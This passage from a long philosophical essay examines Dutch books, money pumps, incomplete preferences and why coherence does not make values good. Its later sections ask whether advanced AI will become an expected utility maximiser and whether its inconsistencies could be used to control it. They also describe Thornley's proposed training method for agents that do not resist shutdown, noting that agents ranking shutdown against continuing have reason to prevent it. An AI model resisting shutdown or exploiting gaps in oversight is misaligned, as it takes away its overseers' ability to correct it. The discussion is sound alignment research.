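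Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of clouds tomorrow morning and a 40% chance of clouds followed by rain. Their probability of rain, assuming clouds, is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. But they plan to put the chance of rain at only 60% if they do see clouds. The exploiter sells them three tickets the night before, all at fair prices:

- $1 if there are clouds and then rain, for 40 cents.
- 80 cents if the morning is clear, for 40 cents.
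- 20 cents if the morning is cloudy, for 10 cents.

They have paid 90 cents. If the morning is clear, they collect 80 cents. If it is cloudy, they collect 20 cents, and the exploiter offers 60 cents for the rain ticket. They accept because they now think rain is 60% likely, which brings their total to 80 cents again. They lose 10 cents in either case.

The exploiter had to know the plan in advance. If someone changes their mind without having settled on a rule for doing so, the exploiter has no basis for the first three bets. Skyrms (1993) therefore treats coherence over time as a property of a strategy for revising beliefs, not of a pair of beliefs held on different days. The exploiter also needs a list of things the agent might learn that don't overlap. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has shown that if the possibilities overlap, even an agent that follows conditionalization can lose.

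*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much an exploiter can take this way. It compares a model's current prediction with the average of the predictions the model expects to make after seeing new data. The total variation distance between the two, D, is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Under the paper's betting rules, which limit the parties' liabilities, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the starting wealth. If a model puts the chance of rain at 50% but expects its updated forecasts to average 40%, D is 0.1 and the exploiter can take about 9%.

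This calculation doesn't show whether 50% or 40% is closer to the truth, and both may be far off. Replacing the current forecast with the expected one would remove the conflict without making the model any better informed. Reason and colleagues also studied models that choose which data to collect next. Several formulas for making that choice are equivalent if the model is coherent, but for every approximate model in the study, the formulas led to different choices. How much harm the disagreement did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. The researchers treat incoherence as a sign that a model may have a problem, not as proof that it does.

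Filbry and colleagues tested updating directly, using a game of twenty questions about animals and an invented world in which the model had to identify a protein from experiments. In the game, they compared each model's conclusions with what followed from its own earlier probabilities. In the protein world, they fixed the starting probabilities and the reliability of every experiment, so there was one right answer. Models that had to answer without first reasoning ended up giving the truth a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal updater did. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 matched the ideal updater in the simpler version of the protein task. In a harder version that required a simulation, the models identified the right method but made up the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro closed the gap once it ran code.

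But a sure loss over time does not always reveal a fault. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, people should trust their own future opinions. If I suppose that I will later give something a probability of 10%, I should give it 10% on that supposition now. An exploiter can make a Dutch book against anyone who violates this principle. But William Talbott described a diner who had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. In a year the diner will have forgotten, and will put the chance at 10% because they eat spaghetti one day in ten. If the diner is sure to forget, an exploiter could sell them a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if they had spaghetti last night, then buy it back in a year for 10 cents. Still, the diner should not become less confident now. David Christensen's example is a drug that will temporarily make someone believe they can fly. Trusting that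 future opinion would be a mistake, even though distrusting it leaves the person open to a Dutch book.

### A warning about money or a sign of contradiction

As practical advice, the Dutch book argument is weak. An exploiter may never turn up, and an agent that meets one can decline to bet. The same incoherent probabilities would also bring the agent a guaranteed gain if it and the exploiter swapped sides on every bet. Alan Hájek, who called this the Czech Book argument, also answered it. If agents accept bets that are fair or better than fair, coherent agents can have guaranteed gains too, but only incoherent agents are open to guaranteed losses.

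A person can also reasonably find each of two bets acceptable but refuse to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. They might risk $2 on either bet but not $4 on both, because they don't want to walk. People can also be incoherent without being careless. Fermat's Last Theorem is necessarily true, so the probability axioms, if they cover all necessary truths, require a probability of 1 for it. Someone who has never heard of the proof may have good reason to be less sure.

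Many philosophers therefore hold that the Dutch book only reveals a contradiction that exists whether or not anyone bets. Ramsey suggested this when he wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Someone who prices the two narrow ranges together at 0.7833 and the wide range at 0.8167 has given the same thing two prices. Skyrms writes in *Coherence* that doubts about ever meeting a cunning bettor concern the "dramatic device" and do not affect the underlying logic. He sets aside complications like the bus fare by supposing that people care only about gold, and that an extra ounce is worth the same to them however much they have.

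On this view, the contradiction lies in how the agent values bets. Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) argues that it lies in the beliefs themselves. He imagined beings that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", its beliefs would be flawed, even though it would never value a bet. Christensen proposed that a degree of belief justifies certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even if the believer has no inclination to bet. If a set of beliefs justifies odds that guarantee a loss, and anyone could work this out without looking at the world, the fault lies in the beliefs.

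The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs justify bets only in combination with some account of what the payoffs are worth, so the guaranteed loss shows that beliefs and values together are at fault. Christensen later limited the argument to imaginary agents that care only about money and value every dollar equally, but the objection applies to them too. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a test closer to logic. An agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. By this test, violating the probability axioms makes an agent incoherent but violating Reflection does not, so the spaghetti diner passes.

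Nobody can trade on the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, so their study makes sense only if a Dutch book can reveal inconsistency without a real bet. They use hypothetical profits to measure that inconsistency. But coherence pressure depends on actual losses, and an agent loses no money from an inconsistency that nobody bets against.

Incoherence does reduce accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar credit earlier work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues with showing that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average whatever happens. For example, shifting each of the three stock probabilities by 0.0111, as before, gives about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. If the return falls outside both narrow ranges, the sum of the squared errors drops from 0.9739 to 0.9735. It also drops by about 0.0004 if the return falls in either range. The adjusted forecast is better in every possible case, and anyone could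 have made the adjustment before the market opened. A forecaster whose pay or training depends on accuracy therefore has a reason to become coherent even if it never meets an exploiter. But the guaranteed improvement here is tiny compared with errors of nearly 1, and no consistency check can remove the rest of the error.

### What evidence adds

Andrews and Sarkar distinguish coherence from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. The forecaster is coherent because no set of bets at their prices guarantees a loss, since they would break even in the one outcome they consider possible. They will lose heavily when the market opens, but only because their forecast is wrong, and an exploiter would have to know something about stocks to profit from the error.

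Evidence can correct a mistaken belief that coherence allows. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives the remaining 1% to its being fair. The coin is fair, and 20 tosses produce ten heads and ten tails. A head and a tail together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the coin is biased and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is fair, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. After ten pairs the odds have fallen from 99:1 to about 1:276, and the person is more than 99% sure that the coin is fair. Their probabilities were coherent throughout. Someone who began certain that the coin was biased would also have been coherent, but would never have changed their mind, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

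The tosses could settle the question because they had different probabilities under the two hypotheses. A goal that an agent holds for its own sake, like the burglar's, involves no prediction, so no run of tosses can count against it. Losses from a money pump don't provide the missing evidence, because they show that preferences conflict but not which ones to give up.

Hume allowed that facts can change a desire for something wanted only as a means. Evidence could also change the more specific desires of an agent that already wanted to do whatever is right, or whatever some person would want, if the agent could tell what counts as evidence about that. Observation would not supply the general aim itself.

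Another candidate is the agent's own later preferences. People often trust their future beliefs because they expect to know more by then, and someone might likewise treat a future change in their values as a discovery. Talbott's diner and Christensen's drug show that even beliefs deserve this trust only when they change through learning, rather than through forgetting or intoxication. We can often tell the difference by checking the beliefs against facts, but to do so for values we would first need a standard for what counts as learning, which neither the axioms of probability nor those of preference provide.

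## How an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility

Money pumps can exploit agents with some kinds of inconsistent preferences, and Dutch books can exploit agents with inconsistent probabilities. Writers on AI safety have often combined these results into the larger claim that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better by the agent's own preferences, whatever happens. An agent is coherent, as the term is used here, if its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so that one utility function describes them. If the larger claim were true, and advanced AI systems avoided dominated strategies, they would all be coherent.

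In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. The claim seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from "a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley went through the theorems that later writers cited for the claim and found that none supports it.

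### What the cited theorems establish

Several of these theorems are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which involve no trades or losses. The statistician Leonard Savage's version differs mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Cox's theorem concerns only degrees of belief, and shows that those meeting certain conditions behave like probabilities. The Dutch book theorems do involve guaranteed losses, but they also constrain only beliefs, so an agent with consistent probabilities can still have circular preferences.

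The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. Suppose a guess on a coin toss costs $1 and returns $3 if it is right. A right guess gains $2, a wrong guess loses $1, and declining to guess gains nothing. Guessing heads doesn't dominate declining, because it does worse if the coin lands tails, and the same is true of guessing tails if the coin lands heads. But an agent that guesses heads or tails with equal probability gains 50 cents on average however the coin lands, so this policy dominates declining. Declining also fails to maximise expected value, whatever the agent believes about the coin. If the probability of heads is p, guessing heads is worth 3p − 1 dollars and guessing tails is worth 2 − 3p dollars. These add up to $1, so at least one of them is worth 50 cents or more.

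The theorem generalises this match between policies that no other policy dominates and policies that maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the example works only because every result has a value in dollars. The theorem likewise assumes that the agent can already rank all possible results, so that its preferences are complete and transitive, which are two of the axioms the argument was supposed to establish.

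Some readers objected to the title, and one compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. That is a fair complaint about the title, but Thornley replied that it doesn't matter what people call the theorems if none of them proves the claim.

Money-pump arguments could still support the claim, but they need premises about how agents choose, and most also need Completeness. Thornley points out that Gustafsson assumes it in his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. The pumps against circular preferences don't need this assumption, because the agent ranks every pair of options they use. But an agent can have no circular preferences and still have no utility function, as the next example shows.

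### Preferences with gaps

Someone offered two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, is indifferent if they have no preference between the pots but would choose whichever one gained an eleventh bill. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which Completeness rules out.

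No utility function can describe the gap. It would have to assign the same number to the egg, the album, and the egg with a dollar, but the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

A series of choices can reveal a gap in someone's preferences, though economists who equate preference with choice may object that the person will take something if they have to. Suppose someone picks the egg over the album, later swaps the egg for the album at no charge, and then refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If their preferences haven't changed, the first two choices suggest that they prefer neither item to the other. The refusal suggests that they aren't indifferent either, because an indifferent person would have accepted the egg and the dollar.

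The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997. The agent prefers the egg to the egg with a $1 charge, but ranks neither against the album. The exploiter offers to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg with a $1 charge. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both, which would leave it with the egg and $1 less. That is a dominated strategy, because it could have kept the egg without losing the dollar. But unlike the agent with circular preferences, it could have refused either swap without acting against any preference.

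Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the chance of this loss: the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that swaps the egg (A) for the album has turned down A. When the exploiter offers A-minus, the rule excludes it because the agent prefers A. The agent keeps the album, which it does not consider worse than the egg.

The rule never makes the agent act against a preference if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming, and reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But because the agent's preferences are transitive, Z would also be worse than X, so the rule would exclude it too. Both remaining options would then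 be worse than X, and an agent that reasoned backwards would have foreseen this and taken X.

An agent with circular preferences has no such guarantee. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's tree with three forks, the agent pays $1 to keep its own apple if it doesn't follow the rule. If it refused to pay, the rule would exclude the pear at the second fork, because the agent prefers the apple minus $1. The rule would then exclude the quince at the third fork, because the agent prefers the pear. The agent would keep its apple for free, but only by refusing a quince that it prefers to the apple.

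### What the rule costs

The agent has to remember the options it has turned down. It can forget any that are worse than another on its list, since the better one already excludes everything the worse one does, but it could still have many to store after a long series of offers. After an unexpected event, the rule could also forbid every available option. If the album burned and the exploiter then offered A-minus or nothing, both options would be worse than A, so the rule would need an exception.

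The rule also makes choices depend on history. Suppose two people with the same preferences each hold a wedding album and are offered A-minus for it. The one who found the album in an attic may accept, but the one who gave up the egg for it must refuse. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Gustafsson repeated his objection that a lost opportunity gives the agent no reason to choose differently. He added that the wish to avoid the pump cannot justify the rule by itself, because an agent could also avoid the pump by completing its preferences. Thornley answered that Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, while his own is about what advanced AI will do. He needs only the possibility that such an AI will follow the rule, and the AI may remember its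 past choices better than people do. This answer seems sufficient for coherence pressure, because the pressure works through losses, and an agent that follows the rule avoids them whether or not it is rational.

A more serious worry is that the rule may gradually make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. An agent that gave up the egg for the album now behaves as if it preferred the album to A-minus, and each option it turns down further restricts what it can choose later. Thornley accepted that this might eventually happen, but only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

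In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) studied a version of the rule that applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and looks ahead neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome.

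Petersen also found that the gaps can close only so far when the agent keeps encountering options it did not foresee. For example, a mule might rank bales of hay by size and buckets of water by size, but be unable to rank hay against water. However many choices it has made, the rule will always leave it free to choose between some bale and some bucket. In general, at least as many options stay open as there are separate groups like hay and water.

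The result does not cover every gap, because the proof assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps probably violate this assumption. For example, someone who cannot rank the egg against the album would probably take the egg plus $1 million over the album. They can compare the egg plus $1 million with both the album and the egg alone, but they cannot compare the album with the egg.

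### Keeping to a plan

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a more general way of using the past, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the outset and carries it out, even if a later step goes against its preferences at the time. According to Petersen, AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version called "updatelessness".

Resolute choice can protect an agent that violates Independence, such as the one in the game with two draws. That agent holds the $45 plan and prefers it at the outset, but would swap it for a sure $30 if it got through the first draw and the exploiter offered. The exploiter asks for $1 to leave it alone, and the agent could do one of three things:

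| Plan | What it offers at the outset |
|---|---|
| Pay the exploiter to leave | 20% chance of $45, with $1 less |
| Refuse to pay, and later accept the $30 | 25% chance of $30 |
| Refuse to pay, and later refuse the $30 | 20% chance of $45 |

An agent that decides afresh at each step pays the dollar, because it can't rely on itself to refuse the $30. A resolute agent refuses both offers and keeps its 20% chance of $45 without paying anything. The exploiter gets nothing, although the agent's preferences still violate Independence and no utility function over the sums of money represents them.

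This approach has a different drawback. In the quarter of games where the agent gets through the first draw, it must refuse a sure $30 that it prefers to its gamble. In 5% of all games it refuses the $30 and wins nothing. The strategy is not dominated, because refusing brings it $45 in another 20% of games, but the agent does override a clear preference. Thornley's rule never requires that of an agent that has transitive preferences and can look ahead, so Gustafsson's objection that the past should not count is harder to dismiss here. A person might also lack the willpower to refuse the $30, though an AI system or its developer might be able to settle that choice in advance.

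Resolve protects the agent only in situations it has planned for. Suppose an unexpected exploiter charged the agent $1 before the first draw to switch from the $30 plan to the $45 plan, then offered to switch it back for another $1. The agent would have no plan for the second offer and might accept. It could instead do what it would have planned if it had known about both offers, but it would then have to reconstruct plans for situations it never foresaw.

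### Filling the gaps in advance

John Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim after Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that such an agent could do better by committing in advance to fill its gaps.

In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John rates mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1. David rates mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either topping. Their preferences have the same pattern as those of the person with the egg and the album. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

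Suppose that out of 100 evenings, ten start with a mushroom pizza and an offer of anchovy, and 90 start with an anchovy pizza and an offer of pepperoni. If David and John both keep their vetoes, they eat ten mushroom and 90 anchovy pizzas, which are worth 280 to David and 110 to John. If they both gave up their vetoes, they would eat ten anchovy and 90 pepperoni pizzas, and David's total would drop to 210. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a randomised contract. Before the first evening, John gives up his veto, and David draws lots with a one-in-nine chance of giving up his. On average, they now eat 90 anchovy and ten pepperoni pizzas. The contract in effect replaces ten mushroom pizzas with ten pepperoni, which raises David's expected total to 290 and John's to 120.

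A utility function can describe how the pair behaves after the draw, whichever way it goes. If David gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy tie for first. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with this pattern of gaps has a similar incentive to remove it, and that an agent without the pattern already maximises some utility function.

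They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David must agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no odds that suit them both. John and David are also short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This combination better fits an agent whose designer or training process sets its preferences beforehand than one that plans for itself.

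An agent that plans for itself can sometimes get the gain without a contract. If it has a mushroom pizza and knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it can see that accepting both trades is better than keeping the mushroom, so under Petersen's rule it accepts the anchovy. It can then keep the anchovy or trade it for the pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them.

The 100 evenings are a harder case, because no single evening includes both offers. An agent that planned for all of them together would still see that keeping both vetoes is dominated. But in this example, every plan that avoids domination ranks first or joint first under some fixed weighting of John's and David's ratings. The randomised contract, for instance, comes joint first if David's ratings count double. Once the agent settles on such a plan, it behaves as if it had a utility function.

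Wentworth raised this kind of objection in the comments on Petersen's post. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the way repeated choices might fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Wentworth wrote that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". Petersen answered that the agent had no ranking when it chose, and that it might choose differently if it faced the same options again. That reply is enough to refute the claim that gaps force an agent into dominated strategies. But Wentworth's objection still matters for predicting an agent that plans far ahead, because such an agent may show few signs of its gaps after it starts to act.

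Even if the agent does fill its gaps, avoiding losses does not determine how it should fill them. Some undominated plans favour John and others favour David, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice between them to bargaining. Filling the gaps carelessly could also make the agent worse off. Comparing everything properly may take a great deal of thought, and one commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that an agent that fills its gaps arbitrarily could violate Transitivity. Suppose the agent with the egg decides that it prefers B to A and A-minus to B. It already prefers A to A-minus, so its preferences now form a circle. It could previously refuse the exploiter's swaps without acting against its preferences, but now it prefers to make each one.

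### How far advanced AI is likely to go

Bales considers whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation by becoming an expected utility maximiser. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, the most capable systems will survive, and AI will help to improve later versions. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make AI harder to exploit. Bales accepts that they probably will, but doubts that they will remove every inconsistency.

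Successful institutions can remain exploitable. Companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. This can give a board circular preferences, where it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the weakness does little harm in practice or because majority voting has benefits that outweigh it.

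Bales argues that the benefits of consistency are smaller than they seem. To exploit an AI's preferences, someone has to know what they are and have the will and the means to exploit them. For example, if the preferences concern a rare mineral, the exploiter needs access to the mineral. A consistent AI would also still be open to fraud, threats and better-informed traders, so an adversary that could not use a money pump might try one of those instead.

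Making an AI consistent may have greater drawbacks than it seems. Developers could put the same effort into improving another ability, such as financial reasoning. If the AI represents the world in enough detail, maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, although the AI might be able to approximate it. An AI that designs its own successor may also have a reason not to make it consistent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might instead prefer A to C and pay to trade C for A, which the original AI would see as paying for something worse.

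Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full consistency plausibly outweigh the benefits. He thinks exploitation will push AI closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations it is likely to encounter and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. He adds that we would learn little from this without some idea of the utility function, because any behaviour maximises some function. He is less sceptical than Thornley about Completeness and suspects the money pump for it succeeds as a way of predicting AI behaviour, though he does not develop the argument.

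A commenter on Thornley's post defended a similarly weakened form of the coherence argument. On this view, the prediction was only ever that AI would be coherent enough that people could not rely on its inconsistencies to control it, not that it would be perfectly coherent. This is easier to defend than the original claim, and it does not depend on a theorem. But rough coherence is a good guide to behaviour only if the exceptions are unimportant. An agent could satisfy the axioms in almost everything it does and still have a gap in the comparison that matters most. If it followed a rule like Thornley's, money pumps would give it little reason to close that gap.

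Thornley hopes to use such a gap to build AI that does not resist shutdown, because an agent that ranks shutting down against continuing to run will usually have a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a training method that reduces an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses courses of action of the same length. The best policy is then to pick a length at random and do as well as possible within it.

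## Why becoming coherent does not make values good

Some agents can avoid exploitation without satisfying all four axioms. But even if coherence pressure removed every inconsistency, whether an agent's values improved would depend on which preferences it ended up with. A simple way to examine this is to count the possibilities. In this count, coherence means only Completeness and Transitivity, the options involve no chance, and the agent is never indifferent between two options.

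Three options make three pairs, and the agent can prefer either member of each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of preference. Two of them are circles, one in each direction, and the other six are rankings. Yudkowsky counts the same six for onion, pineapple and mushroom pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, and adds that nothing in his argument shows pineapple to be better than mushroom. As the number of options grows, rankings quickly become rare:

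| Options | Pairs | Patterns | Rankings | Patterns that are rankings | Rankings with a given option first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 1 in 9 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of strict preference between pairs. Only 10! (10 × 9 × … × 1) of these patterns, about one in 10 million, are consistent rankings. By this measure, coherence is a very strict requirement.

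But coherence does not favour any of the options. Suppose one of the ten is to flood a town and another is to build it a hospital. If the flood comes first, the other nine options can follow in any order, which gives 9! = 362,880 rankings, a tenth of the total. The hospital comes first in the same number. The flood also ranks above the hospital in exactly half of the rankings, because swapping the two turns each ranking with the flood higher into one with the hospital higher.

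Coherence does make the agent more likely to have a clear favourite, but it raises the chance equally for the hospital and the flood. Among all 35 trillion patterns, each of them beats the other nine options in one out of 512. Among the rankings, each does so in one out of ten, about 51 times as often.

Adding lotteries and the other two axioms does not break this symmetry. If an agent satisfies all four axioms and has utility function u, then an agent with utility function −u reverses every one of its preferences. The second agent also satisfies the axioms because, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, any agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function does.

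Real agents do not get their preferences at random, so these shares are not forecasts. Suppose an agent's upbringing or training gives it a 60% chance of preferring one particular option to each of two others, and a 50% chance of preferring either of those two to the other. If the three preferences form independently, they make a circle 24% of the time. The favoured option comes first in 0.36/0.76, or about 47%, of the remaining cases, and each of the others in about 26%. Removing the circles leaves the bias from the upbringing or training in place, and would do so even if the favoured option were the flood.

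### Repairs that go either way

An agent might do better by repairing its preferences than by drawing a ranking at random. But a money pump gives it no guidance on how to repair them. Imagine a prison governor who prefers teaching the inmates a trade to leaving them alone, because fewer of them reoffend. He prefers leaving them alone to beating them, because beatings cause riots. And he prefers beating them to teaching them, because he is angry about their crimes. A consultant who charges $1 for each change of policy can take $3 from him and return him to the policy he started with. He can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

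| Preference he reverses | Ranking he is left with, best first |
|---|---|
| Beating over teaching | Teach, leave alone, beat |
| Teaching over leaving alone | Leave alone, beat, teach |
| Leaving alone over beating | Beat, teach, leave alone |

Each repair stops the loss completely by changing a single preference, so the governor cannot choose between them by looking for the smallest change. He could also adopt any of the other three possible rankings, but each would require reversing two preferences instead of one.

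He might give up whichever preference is weakest. Suppose he would pay up to $10 to beat the inmates instead of teaching them, $5 to teach them instead of leaving them alone, and $2 to leave them alone instead of beating them. Giving up the $2 preference would leave him with the cruellest ranking. If his anger made beating them worth only $2 more to him than teaching them, and his fear of riots made leaving them alone worth $10 more than beating them, the same rule would leave him with the kindest ranking, even though the consultant takes $3 per circuit in both cases.

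Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, doubts there is a well-defined right way for an agent to correct its inconsistent preferences, and suggests that how it corrects them will depend on its design. If the corrected preferences stay close to the original ones, as she expects for the creature in her example with red and blue balls, then the original preferences will largely determine whether the new ones are kind or cruel.

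Moral reasoning has the same difficulty. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man in front of it to save the same five. *Human errors, human values*, a discussion on LessWrong, observes that utilitarians resolve the inconsistency by approving of both acts, because they give the analogy between the cases more weight than the intuition that pushing the man is wrong. Someone who accepted the analogy but gave the intuition more weight could condemn both acts instead. Someone who denied that the cases are alike would have no inconsistency to resolve.

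### What consistency improves

Coherence does have benefits, and Yudkowsky illustrates them best with a hospital example. It comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which an administrator called Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has a budget of $100 million and a list of other possible purchases, including a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three lives and $10,000 of hygiene training that would save about 100. He wants to save as many lives as possible and does not care about money.

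Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, each of which would have saved three people for $100,000. He has paid $1,000,000 for one life and refused to pay about $33,000 for another, so no single price per life fits both decisions. The same money could have saved 30 people. Yudkowsky argues that if nobody could rearrange Robert's spending to save more people, then his choices must fit some consistent price per life, such as $500,000. He will have bought whatever saved lives for less than that and rejected whatever cost more.

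The argument works only if purchases are small compared with the budget. Otherwise, Robert may have to pass up a bargain because he can't afford it, or spend his last $4 million on a slightly worse one. He also doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

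Yudkowsky notes that none of this proves that Robert should want to save as many lives as possible. He might value one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, and many people would still call that valuing human life. But he would have to apply that ratio consistently to avoid needless deaths. To adapt Yudkowsky's example of a trader who exchanges apples for oranges, suppose Robert gives up saving eight grandparents to save two children, then gives up one child to save two grandparents and the other child to save three. He ends up saving no extra children and three fewer grandparents, which is worse on any view that values both groups.

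Yudkowsky's argument applies equally to someone in Robert's job who wants as many patients as possible to die. He has to cut $1,000,000 from the budget by cancelling either the transplant, in which case one patient dies, or the ten dialysis machines, in which case 30 die. Unless his cuts fit a consistent price per death, he could cut the same amount and kill more people. If he had planned to cancel the transplant, an adviser who pointed this out would make him more coherent, and 29 more patients would die.

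Coherence, then, helps an agent get more of whatever it wants. Grace compares an incoherent agent to two people who take turns driving a car and want to go to different places. They will not get as far in either direction as one driver would. Becoming more coherent is good if the agent's aims are good, but if the second administrator kept changing his mind, his victims would be safer.

Consistency can still prompt moral improvement in someone who already has a moral aim. Yudkowsky mentions that Robert's choices might imply that he values girls more than boys. If Robert also wants to treat all children equally, noticing the conflict may lead him to change how he spends the money. But he could also remove the conflict by deciding that he does not believe in equality. If he changes his spending instead, it will be because he cares more about equality than about his old habits.

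### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Philosophers have imagined agents that are perfectly coherent and still want terrible or absurd things. Allan Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors in reasoning. His preferences satisfy the axioms, as the burglar's do. He would refuse a losing series of trades as reliably as a good person would, because losing money would leave him less to spend on making people suffer.

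Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, takes Hume's character who would rather see the world end than have his finger scratched, and gives him a Doomsday Machine so that he can act on this preference. Parfit thinks the preference may give the character no good reason to act, even if he knows the facts and is thinking clearly. Parfit also imagines someone who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time, even though this person will intensely dislike the pain and get nothing out of it. He argues that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He treats circular preferences as a separate fault, which lies in how a set of desires fits together.

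Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild one next Wednesday. But when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Sharon Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict.

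An exploiter could profit from that conflict. Suppose the man has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays $1 to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead. Early on Tuesday he pays another $1 to switch back, which leaves him with his original appointment and $2 poorer. If he foresees this, he will not pay on Monday unless he can also stop himself from changing his mind. His preferences at each moment could satisfy every axiom, but his preferences on Monday conflict with those on Tuesday.

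Here too, he could solve the problem by starting to care about future Tuesdays, which most people would consider an improvement. Or he could stop minding pain on Tuesdays when they arrive, and then he would never pay to switch back. This second solution makes his indifference to future Tuesdays fully consistent without removing it. It also makes the indifference easier to understand, because pain is bad largely because we mind it.

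Grace gives a milder example of an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. She argues that nothing inside this agent pushes it to change, because its preferences are consistent. Its owner might have a reason to change it. If the owner would not pay $13 for a red ball on any day, and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have. But this pressure moves the agent towards its owner's values, whatever those are.

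Street defended the coherent eccentrics in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. On her view, people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, so an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to be cruel. She argued that this is less shocking than it sounds, because we tend to picture Caligula as an ordinary human being with one horrible desire, and a real human being would have many other desires that conflict with it. Someone who was cruel without any such conflict would be as strange to us as an alien. Her view does not require anyone to tolerate him, because his victims have their own reasons.

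Parfit and Street disagree about whether an agent like Caligula makes a mistake, but neither has to find a contradiction in what he wants. Only the second point matters for coherence pressure. Even if Caligula is irrational in Parfit's sense, his mistake doesn't make him worse off by his own standards, and an exploiter can't profit from it.

### Smith's claim that desires would converge

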